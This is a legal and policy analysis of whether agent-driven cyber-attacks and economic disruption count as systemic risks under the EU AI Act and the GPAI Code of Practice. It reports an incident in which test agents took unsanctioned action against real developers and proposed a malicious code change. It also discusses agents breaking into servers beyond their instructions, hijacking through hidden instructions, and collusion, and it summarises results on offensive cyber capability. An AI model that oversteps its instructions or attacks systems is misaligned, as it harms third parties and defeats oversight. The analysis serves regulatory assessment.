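Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its Article 55 duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes harmonised standards as operational rules written by European standards bodies. If a provider complies with such a standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the duties the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Following the Code doesn't create that presumption, and the chapter states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence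 of compliance".

A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. It could use a different list of risks, but it would have to justify that list under the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

The Code can't change the Act's definition of systemic risk, and its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. A court could therefore hold that one of the four listed risks isn't systemic for a particular model, or that an unlisted risk is. A provider couldn't defend itself against the second finding merely by pointing out that the Code hadn't listed the risk.

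The Code has more influence than its legal status suggests. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

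### Signatories and revision

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list includes the developers of the three model families behind most widely used agents. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the safety chapter will matter to them only if they develop a systemic-risk model.

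xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign and isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. If any of them provides a systemic-risk model in the EU, it has the same Article 55 duties as a signatory but hasn't promised to assess the four listed risks or to test with realistic tools.

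The third draft recommended reviewing the Code every two years and having a faster procedure for emergencies, but the final safety chapter contains neither. A two-year cycle would put the first review in July 2027. In September 2026, the Commission still offered the July 2025 text and had not announced a revision alongside it.

A task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, first met at the end of January 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, says its job is to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research. The task force could agree on what realistic testing of agents involves without amending the Code. Adding a fifth risk to the mandatory list would be harder because, under the third draft, an update would bind only the companies that signed it.

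## Do large cyber-attacks carried out with agents count?

The risk of large cyber-attacks carried out with agents counts as systemic in most cases. If a frontier model makes large cyber-attacks materially easier or more damaging, that risk can meet all four conditions in Article 3(65), even if an agent carries out most of the attack. Cyber-attacks are the strongest case for including agents because recital 110 and the Code of Practice both name offensive cyber capabilities. The recital refers to the "operational use" of security flaws as well as their discovery, and a model can hardly carry out an operation without tools. The Code lists cyber offence among the four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess.

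For a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, neither the Act nor the Code settles whether large cyber-attacks carried out with agents count as a systemic risk. The answer depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk and on evidence of what models can do. Gardhouse and colleagues find relatively little in the Act itself about the malicious misuse of agents, and find that the extensive requirements come from the Code.

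### A spying campaign run largely by an agent

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic described how hackers had used its agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets.

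The group relied mostly on ordinary security-testing software that anyone can get, so the new element was Claude's ability to plan and carry out long series of steps with it. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret it had stolen.

This is good evidence that people use agents for serious attacks, but weaker evidence that the attacks depended on frontier capabilities. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces others would need to check its estimate. The estimate also measures only the agent's share of the work, which doesn't establish how the campaign would have gone without it. A state-backed group could probably have attacked some of the same targets by hand, though more slowly.

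### What the 2026 tests found

Controlled tests are better at isolating what the model adds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the most detailed series. It includes 95 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single program. According to AISI, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%.

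AISI also estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the length was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows about 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, so these tasks no longer measure the best models well.

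Real attacks involve many steps across many computers, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through without human help.

| Range | What the model faces | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 (May 2026) |
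| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none (December 2026) |

The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

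This comes very close to the swap test. AISI put GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same company, into the same range, and it failed every time. A risk that depends on breaking into networks like this one would therefore meet the capability condition even on the narrow reading. But according to Thesis9, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have the same advantage, the error may explain part of the difference between them.

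The range also had no security team watching it, so the results don't show how often the models would succeed against a well-defended company. The Code requires providers' evaluations to have "external validity", which providers can support by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so a criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have a harder time. The tests are no weaker as evidence that the risk exists, because in the Commission's view refusals reduce a systemic risk but don't disprove it. A provider should therefore test without safeguards to measure the risk, and with them to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

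Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the progress of frontier models with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. The NCSC advised AISI on the design of the harder ranges, so its view isn't an independent check on the results, but it does suggest that the people responsible for defending networks take the results seriously.

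### The hospital attack and the four conditions

In the earlier example, criminals use a coding agent to break into hospital networks in a dozen member states. This risk meets the capability condition if the laboratory builds a copy of a typical hospital network and finds that its new model gets in on most attempts, while the best older model almost never does.

It also meets the condition about negative effects, because the attack would endanger patients and public security, and recital 110 and AISI's results show that such attacks are reasonably foreseeable. The impact on the Union market would be significant if the hospitals had to close for weeks, because they buy medicines and equipment from all over the EU and some patients would be unable to work without treatment.

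The condition about spread "across the value chain" is the hardest to apply. The attack does not meet it on the literal reading, and neither would most deliberate misuse. The attack does meet it on the broader reading, because the start-up's agent is only one of many built on the model, and hospitals share laboratories, software suppliers and payment services.

### How large and how sophisticated?

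Article 3(65) sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't mention sophistication. The Code's definition refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", but it wouldn't make much sense to exclude a single attack or one that uses familiar methods, even though the phrase could be read that way.

The definition explicitly includes attacks on critical systems, so a single attack on an electricity grid can be large enough to count. It also includes making attacks significantly easier for malicious people, and an attack whose individual steps are ordinary can still do harm. Most of the tools used in the campaign Anthropic described, for example, were freely available.

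A made-up example shows why scale matters more than novelty. Ten criminals working by hand break into 4 small companies a month and cause €50,000 of damage at each, or €200,000 a month. With agents, they break into 400 companies a month using methods no more sophisticated than before, and the damage rises to €20 million a month, or €240 million a year.

On the broad reading, this increase is specific to high-impact capabilities if weaker models can't do the work unaided. It is less clear that the impact on the market is significant, since €240 million is very little compared with an economy of about €18 trillion. But the provider has to assess the risk from all uses of its model combined, and if 100 gangs used it in the same way, the damage would be €24 billion a year.

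The cost of an attack matters for the same reason. At $50 a run, 1,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $50,000. Under the Code, providers should protect their own models against criminal groups and other non-state attackers, which its glossary describes as roughly ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The $50,000 and €1 million figures measure different things, and the simulated network had no defenders. But if agents gave one person with a modest budget even a fraction of that group's ability, many more people could attempt a serious attack.

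A provider needn't treat every computer crime as a systemic risk. If someone uses an agent to guess a neighbour's password and read their email, the harm is limited to one person. A short program can do the same, and no plausible number of such cases would disrupt the Union market.

### When a cheaper tool would have done

An attack is poor evidence of a systemic risk if a less capable tool would have served the attacker just as well. Under Recital 111 of the Act, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A criminal who buys a stolen password and logs in with it doesn't need such capabilities, even if a frontier model wrote the email to the seller.

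The answer can also depend on who the attacker is. A frontier model may mainly save time for a state-backed team, which already has the skills, but it may enable an amateur to succeed at an attack that would otherwise fail. The provider has to consider both cases, and both can count on the broad reading, because people will attempt an attack more often if it takes hours instead of weeks.

The comparison also changes quickly. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall it or keep users from removing its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the frontier in offensive cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives these estimates and reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges. Neither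 completed AISI's hardest range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download in November, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June.

On the narrow reading, breaking into networks like those three stopped being specific to frontier models after about five months. Breaking into Zero Energy is still specific to them, at least until an open-weight model does it too. On the broad reading, breaking into a network can remain specific to frontier models even after an open-weight model has done it, because a frontier model that succeeds much more often still adds to the risk.

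The Act doesn't specify the date for this comparison, but it should be the date on which the provider has to assess the risk, not the date of an attack. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in June without testing its cyber abilities, and criminals use it to attack hospitals in December. If a competitor caught up in November and a court compared the model with what was available in December, the laboratory could escape responsibility for failing to make the required assessment in June.

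AI companies can still have duties to address the risk after a strong open-weight model is released. Moonshot AI would have to meet the Article 55 duties if it placed Kimi on the EU market and Kimi counted as a model with systemic risk. A frontier laboratory must also keep assessing what its own model adds to the risk beyond Kimi.

The Code takes cheaper alternatives into account only for some purposes. A signatory is exempt from the commitment to protect its model against theft if the model is less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little. It can also skip external testing of a new model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. But it can't leave cyber offence off its list of risks to assess on the grounds that criminals have alternatives.

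### Who directs the attack

Article 3(65) doesn't mention intent, so the risk of an attack can be systemic whether a criminal orders the attack or an agent starts it unprompted while working on something else. Recital 110 covers both cases, referring to "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control".

The difference matters for what a provider has to test. For criminal misuse, it has to test what the model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it, and how well the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring hold up. These safeguards may not help if a customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into another company's server to complete it. For that case, the provider has to test how often the model goes beyond its instructions, especially when it gets stuck. Under the Code, criminal misuse is cyber offence, while a break-in that the customer never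 asked for fits better under loss of control, since nobody could reliably direct the agent.

Some incidents are only partly intended. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber test. They discovered that agents had taken what AISI's *Incident Report* calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. They had wanted the agents to carry out an attack, but not on these people and organisations.

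The model was Claude Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One of the developers rejected a malicious change that an agent had proposed to their code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI then scanned around 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. It noted that the test conditions don't reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation for defensive security work.

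Like other propensities, a tendency to attack without permission isn't enough by itself to make a risk systemic. A weak agent that tries to break into a bank and fails every time creates little risk. The danger is greatest when ability and tendency increase together. The breach of Hugging Face in July showed that such attacks can do real damage.

A provider can't escape its duties under Article 55 by arguing that a criminal's free choice breaks the link between the model and the harm. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce risks in advance, and cyber offence would make no sense as a systemic risk if a criminal's involvement were enough to exclude it. The argument might still help in a lawsuit over who must pay for the damage.

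### A risk without a disaster

The Act attaches different duties to *risks*, which could happen, and *incidents*, which have happened. Two hypothetical cases show how much the two can differ.

Suppose security researchers use a frontier model to audit software that most websites depend on, and find a critical flaw. The developers release an emergency fix, but word of the flaw leaks early. A few attackers break into decoy servers that researchers deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass attack follows.

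The damage is small compared with what could have happened. If criminals had run the same audit first and kept the results secret, they could have attacked websites across the EU before anyone else knew a fix was needed. That would easily have had a significant impact on the Union market, so the episode is useful evidence of a systemic risk, even though the people who found the flaw were trying to make the web safer.

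It doesn't prove that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. To show that, the provider would have to run the swap test, giving older models the same code, the same tools and a fair amount of time. If the older models found the same flaw, the newest model would have added little beyond speed.

The same ability can also reduce the risk if defenders can use it first. The Code therefore lists limiting early access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. Anthropic's invitation-only release of Mythos 5 follows this approach. The approach works only while attackers lack a comparable model, and at the current pace that advantage may last only months.

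### A disaster without much new capability

Suppose thieves steal several billion euros from a cryptocurrency exchange. They trick employees into giving them access to its network, then hijack an AI tool that the exchange uses to move funds.

The thieves exploit a tool that already has access inside the company, so they don't need a frontier model of their own.

The size of the loss doesn't make this a systemic risk. The capability condition requires evidence that the advanced capabilities of the model inside the tool made the theft materially more likely or more severe. A weaker model with the same access might have been at least as easy to hijack. The main causes would then be the tool's permissions and the exchange's controls, much as with the shop that gave its agent the wrong password.

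Further facts could change this assessment. The tool's model might have been able to navigate the exchange's systems when older models couldn't. Or a flaw in a widely used model might let criminals hijack the agents of thousands of companies at once. That would even satisfy the literal reading of "across the value chain", because every product built on the model would inherit the flaw. The flaw would still have to come with advanced capabilities, such as a readiness to carry out instructions, hidden in a document, that are too long and complicated for a weaker model to follow.

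If the tool ran on a systemic-risk model, the model's provider would probably still have to report the theft to the AI Office, because serious harm to property counts as a serious incident whether or not it comes from a systemic risk. Under the Code, the provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

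The software flaw, by contrast, probably didn't cause a serious incident, because the only victims were decoys. At most it was a "near miss" under the Code, meaning a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks under the Code, so they can't wait for a successful mass attack before considering the danger.

A provider's report to the AI Office must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. For the theft from the exchange, that analysis would give investigators what they need to repeat the hijacking with a weaker model. The Code says explicitly that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a report doesn't determine whether the underlying risk is systemic.

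## Does widespread economic disruption by agents count?

Only some forms of widespread economic disruption by agents count as systemic risks. The best candidate is a sudden failure in a market or payment system when many agents do the same thing at once. Gradual job losses could qualify in principle, but they haven't so far been tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Concentration of economic power could qualify if a few companies had exclusive use of much better agents, but ordinary differences in who can afford an agent would not.

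### Economic harm in the definition

Economic harm can presumably be systemic in some cases, because Article 3(65) requires a significant impact on the Union market. But the economy isn't one of the five interests the article lists, so an economic risk has to either qualify as harm to "society as a whole" or affect the market because of the models' reach.

Recital 110's mention of economic security supports counting market failures as systemic risks more than it supports counting job losses. In EU policy, economic security normally means protection from dangers such as broken supply chains, attacks on infrastructure and economic pressure from other countries, rather than job security.

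Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it is uncertain whether a risk must meet all the requirements in the definition. This matters less than usual for economic harm, because an impact on the market is the easiest condition for it to meet, though the capability condition is much harder.

An impact on the market also isn't necessarily a harm. If a better accounting agent displaces a worse one, the market has changed, but through normal competition. Since the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, a provider doesn't have to treat every change its model causes as a risk.

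Economic harm isn't one of the Code of Practice's four mandatory risks, but that doesn't exclude it from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code can't change. The Code also lists economic security and concentration of power as examples for signatories to consider when they look for risks beyond those four.

### When many agents do the same thing

Suppose 2,000 companies let agents manage their spare cash, and each company keeps €5 million at the same bank. A false rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Each agent has a 10% chance of believing the rumour and moving the money elsewhere.

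If the agents run on unrelated models and make their mistakes independently, about 200 of them withdraw, and almost never more than 250. The bank loses about €1 billion, which it can pay if it has €3 billion in cash.

Suppose all 2,000 agents run on the same model and read the rumour in the same way. There is a 90% chance that none of them withdraws and a 10% chance that they all do, which would take €10 billion out of the bank within minutes. On average, €1 billion leaves the bank in both cases, but only the shared model can bring down a healthy bank. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because their owners give them different instructions and information.

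This is close to what systemic risk means in finance. Kaufman and Scott's definition, which Carey quotes, treats correlated movements among the parts of a system as evidence of systemic risk. Carey also cites a 2003 OECD report, which found that technological connections help people respond to dangers but also give those dangers more ways to spread. The same is true of agents, since a good one might check the rumour and find it false before a human treasurer had read it.

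The bank run meets three of the four conditions fairly easily. If the bank's customers in several member states can't pay wages or suppliers, the impact on the market is significant. The harm affects society as a whole even on the narrow reading, because it damages a shared institution. The models' reach also contributes directly, since the run happens only because so many companies use the same model. The risk literally spreads across the value chain, because every product built on the model may misread the rumour in the same way.

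The capability condition is harder to meet, because a weaker model used by all 2,000 companies would make the same mistake everywhere, and probably more often. A simple program that withdraws the money whenever the bank's share price falls by 10% would also make it, and the Flash Crash of 2010 didn't require anything more advanced than that.

Advanced capabilities could make the run worse in at least two ways. First, a frontier agent that believes the rumour might complete the transfer where a weaker agent would get stuck on the bank's login page. Second, a frontier agent might reason that other agents have seen the rumour and will withdraw. It then makes sense to withdraw first, even if the rumour is probably false, because a run can ruin a healthy bank. In that case the agents aren't making a mistake, and better reasoning makes the run more likely.

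A provider could apply the swap test here by simulating the market with 2,000 copies of the new model, then with 2,000 copies of an older one, and checking whether the older agents wait or fail to transfer the money.

Most evidence on language-model agents in markets still comes from simulations, such as the price-fixing simulations the British regulators described. These simulations make collusion by real agents reasonably foreseeable. They are weaker evidence of how large the harm would be, because real markets have human traders, supervisors and rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

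Price-fixing also differs from a crash because it can continue for years without a visible breakdown. It could have a significant impact on the market if agents did it in many industries. But pricing algorithms at German petrol stations already fixed prices without a language model, so a provider would have to find out whether frontier agents collude more often, in more kinds of market, or in ways that are harder to detect.

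### What the employment data show

The most detailed data on jobs come from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed a sample of records from the payroll provider ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over or speed up the work.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

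The 19% gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or being dismissed. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%.

Using Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to replace human work or to support it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people fell in occupations where AI mostly replaces human work, but was flat or rising where AI mostly supports it. An agent that carries out a whole task is more likely than a chatbot that answers questions to replace human work, but the study doesn't measure the effect of agents separately.

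Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. That matters a lot to those affected,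 but it is small next to France's roughly 27 million employees.

Remote work makes these figures harder to interpret. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and says that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. But companies might have hired fewer people for such jobs for other reasons, such as moving the work abroad.

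Other studies find less disruption. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring in Canada (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). A European Central Bank study concluded that the average firm is more likely to hire extra staff to use and invest in AI (Cyprus Mail, *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds*, 2026). In a euro-area survey discussed by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth.

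These results can be reconciled, because a company can hire AI specialists and stop hiring trainees in the same year without changing its total headcount. An Irish government report quoted in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* found that most of the adjustment came through changes in hiring rather than the loss of existing jobs.

Companies' own explanations of their staffing decisions aren't very reliable evidence of AI's effect on employment. Gizmodo reports that PwC's global chairman cited AI as the reason for abandoning a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026. But France's treasury department, DG Trésor, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they make for other reasons. It concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

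### Could job losses be a systemic risk?

On current evidence, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to find a first job, but it hasn't caused a general fall in employment. That is too little to establish a significant impact on the Union market. However, Article 3(65) also covers reasonably foreseeable effects, so the data so far don't settle the question.

There are some reasons to expect larger effects. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, and the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined other economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's transformation of the economy. Under the precautionary principle in the Code's safety chapter, signatories identifying systemic risks should also consider what would happen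 if current trends in the development and adoption of models continued. A signatory therefore can't dismiss job losses just because total employment is still growing.

Job losses seem at first to meet the capability condition better than a bank run does, because an employer can replace a claims handler with an agent only if the agent is good enough to do the work. Suppose European insurers employ 300,000 claims handlers and would cut 60,000 of these jobs over three years using agents built on old, cheap models, but 100,000 using agents built on a new frontier model. The additional 40,000 losses would be specific to high-impact capabilities, at least on the broad reading.

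In practice, nobody can measure that difference well. A company's decision to cut jobs also depends on interest rates, wages and demand for its products. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, higher productivity can increase employment if customers buy much more when the product gets cheaper. The American data don't measure the difference either, because they begin with models that are now far behind the frontier. If the slowdown in hiring began with those models, that is some evidence that the harm doesn't require today's most advanced capabilities.

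Having many causes doesn't entirely rule out job losses as a systemic risk, just as it doesn't rule out attacks on hospitals. But a laboratory can build a copy of a hospital network to test whether its model can break in, while it can't build a copy of the European labour market to test the model's effect on jobs.

The definition doesn't require a malfunction, so job losses could count even when agents work as intended. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is also working well in a technical sense. But replacing labour with machines is normally lawful and often beneficial. Customers may get cheaper insurance, and some of the claims handlers may find better jobs. A provider would therefore have to show or rule out a harm to society beyond the harms that economic change ordinarily causes.

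Economic disruption could also count as a systemic risk if it harms fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues include the right to work among the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the Charter protects people's freedom to work and to choose an occupation. It doesn't guarantee anyone a particular job, so an employer doesn't infringe that right merely by replacing a worker with an agent.

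The division of powers between the EU and its member states also weighs against including job losses. The EU's founding treaty leaves employment policy largely to member states. Article 114 of the treaty, the main legal basis of the AI Act, also excludes provisions "relating to the rights and interests of employed persons". If Article 55 of the Act were used to protect jobs, a provider could argue that this went beyond what Article 114 allows.

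This argument isn't decisive, because Article 55 regulates the provider of a product. It gives employees no rights and imposes no hiring rules on employers. If a provider had to assess how a model might affect the labour market, member states would still be free to run their own employment policies. A court could nevertheless take the limits of Article 114 into account and refuse to treat job losses alone as harm to "society as a whole".

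Whether job losses count could depend heavily on their speed. If agents replaced 5% of Europe's office workers over ten years, retirement and retraining would absorb much of the change. If that took only six months, many households would stop paying their mortgages at once, tax revenue would fall just as spending on benefits rose, and banks might get into financial trouble. Such a chain reaction, of the kind mentioned in recital 110, would fit the definition of systemic risk much better than gradual job losses would, but the employment studies don't show anything close to it.

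### Concentration of power and unequal access

Gardhouse and colleagues worry that agents will mostly benefit people and companies that already have money and digital skills. Agents may also work less well in some languages, and may take over the simple tasks that beginners learn a profession by doing.

The Act addresses unequal access mainly through non-binding provisions, such as those encouraging the design of systems that people with disabilities can use. It also gives small companies preferential access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing AI. Gardhouse and colleagues say that, at the model level, the Act is "effectively silent" on how to distribute the benefits of agents fairly. The Code goes slightly further by naming concentration of power as a possible risk, but it doesn't specify who should get access to a model or at what price.

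Suppose an AI lab gives one online retailer exclusive use of its best model for two years. The retailer's agents negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once and respond to every competitor's price changes within seconds. Other retailers have to use weaker agents, and many go out of business.

This meets the capability condition on either reading, because the retailer's advantage depends on a model that its competitors can't match. If the retailer comes to dominate several national markets, the impact on the Union market is significant too. It is more debatable whether this harms society as a whole, but everybody relies on competition between companies, and the retailer could raise prices once its competitors had gone.

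The condition about spread is harder to meet when only one company uses the model, because on the literal reading the harm has to pass from the model into many products. The broader reading covers the effects on suppliers, competitors and customers, so the risk could still be systemic.

The case is much weaker when a model is on sale to everyone but some can't afford it. A bakery without an agent misses out on a benefit, but that isn't in itself a harm done by the model. The bakery is harmed if competitors with agents take its customers, but most of the tasks it needs agents for, such as ordering flour or answering emails, don't require frontier capabilities. Cheaper models also tend to catch up. A lead of a few months matters little to a bakery, though it may be long enough for a large retailer to win customers permanently.

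The laboratories may also gain too much power. Since nearly all widely used agents rely on three model families, a laboratory that doubled its prices or cut off a group of customers would affect thousands of products at once. This harm would spread across the value chain. It may be specific to high-impact capabilities if customers can't leave because only the most advanced models can do the work, but not if they stay because of long contracts or the cost of rebuilding their software.

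### What a provider could do about it

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them. This supports a practical objection to counting economic disruption, especially job losses, as a systemic risk. The objection is that a provider can't retrain displaced workers or pay unemployment benefits, so legislators can hardly have meant to make it responsible for job losses.

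The definition doesn't require that a provider be able to reduce a risk, so this objection can't exclude a harm that meets all four conditions. But the objection is likely to affect how courts read the vague parts of the definition. Its strength also depends on the type of disruption.

A laboratory can do quite a lot about agents that act in unison, such as simulating markets before release and training its model to check rumours against reliable sources. If training cut the chance of believing the bank rumour from 10% to 1%, the average loss would fall from €1 billion to €100 million. The full €10 billion run would still be possible, so the laboratory would also need measures that stop the agents from all acting at once. For example, it could introduce a new version gradually, so that thousands of companies' agents don't change their behaviour on the same morning. It could also warn companies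 that build financial agents to limit how much money an agent can move without approval.

The laboratory can't do all of this alone. It may see that many customers are asking its model about the same bank, but it doesn't see their balances or the bank's cash reserves. Banks and exchanges have that information and can stop transfers or trading much more reliably.

Most of the available measures for dealing with job losses provide information. A laboratory can publish data on which tasks its customers automate, as Anthropic does, and give governments advance notice of what its next model will be able to do. Experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) identified external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency as key principles for reducing systemic risks in general. All of these would help governments prepare for job losses, though none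 would directly prevent them.

Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If ordinary job losses were a systemic risk and a laboratory judged them unacceptable, it would have to restrict or withhold its model for doing people's work too well. That would be an awkward result, and it might achieve little. If one laboratory withheld its model from the insurers, they could buy an equally good one from a competitor, and most of the 40,000 additional jobs would disappear anyway. The laboratory would still have to assess the risk, but the competitor's model would limit what the laboratory could do about it. This is a good reason to count job losses as a systemic risk only when they are so fast or extensive that delaying a release would be a sensible response.

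A provider has the most control over concentration of power, because it chooses its customers and sets its prices. It could refuse exclusive deals, give small companies access on the same terms as large ones, and improve its model's performance in smaller European languages. But these measures can conflict with other safety measures. For example, Anthropic's invitation-only release of Mythos 5 makes it harder for criminals to get the model but also gives the invited companies an advantage over everyone else. A provider that assessed only cyber offence would count the restriction as a safeguard and overlook its economic harm.

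### What providers' own frameworks cover

The leading American laboratories publish frameworks describing which dangers they look for and how they respond. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared five companies' frameworks, dated April to September 2025, with the Code. None had a category for economic disruption.

| Company | Main risks in the framework | Role of economic harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
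| Anthropic | CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research, with cyber operations under evaluation | None listed |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical harm, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with long-range autonomy and nuclear harm under research | Helps to define "severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | None listed |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons | None listed |
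| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control | Helps to define catastrophic misuse |

OpenAI defined severe harm as the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyber-attack could therefore count as severe because of what it cost, but OpenAI didn't list market failures or job losses as dangers to test for. xAI similarly used economic damage to measure how bad an act of malicious use would be.

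Meta considered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. The requirement that a danger be new resembles the capability condition in Article 3(65) and would exclude most job losses for the same reason. The irreparability requirement is stricter than anything in the Act, so a bank run whose damage governments could eventually repair would fail Meta's test but might still be a systemic risk under the Act.

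These frameworks are weak evidence of what the law requires, since the companies wrote them partly to set their own priorities. A company may also have considered economic harm in the Model Reports it gives to the AI Office. Still, the frameworks suggest that companies have paid far less attention to economic disruption than to weapons and cyber-attacks. The Code doesn't require this imbalance, and an example framework by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists economic security and concentration of power among the risks that a provider should review.

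## Does the Act reach agents that escape during testing, before release?

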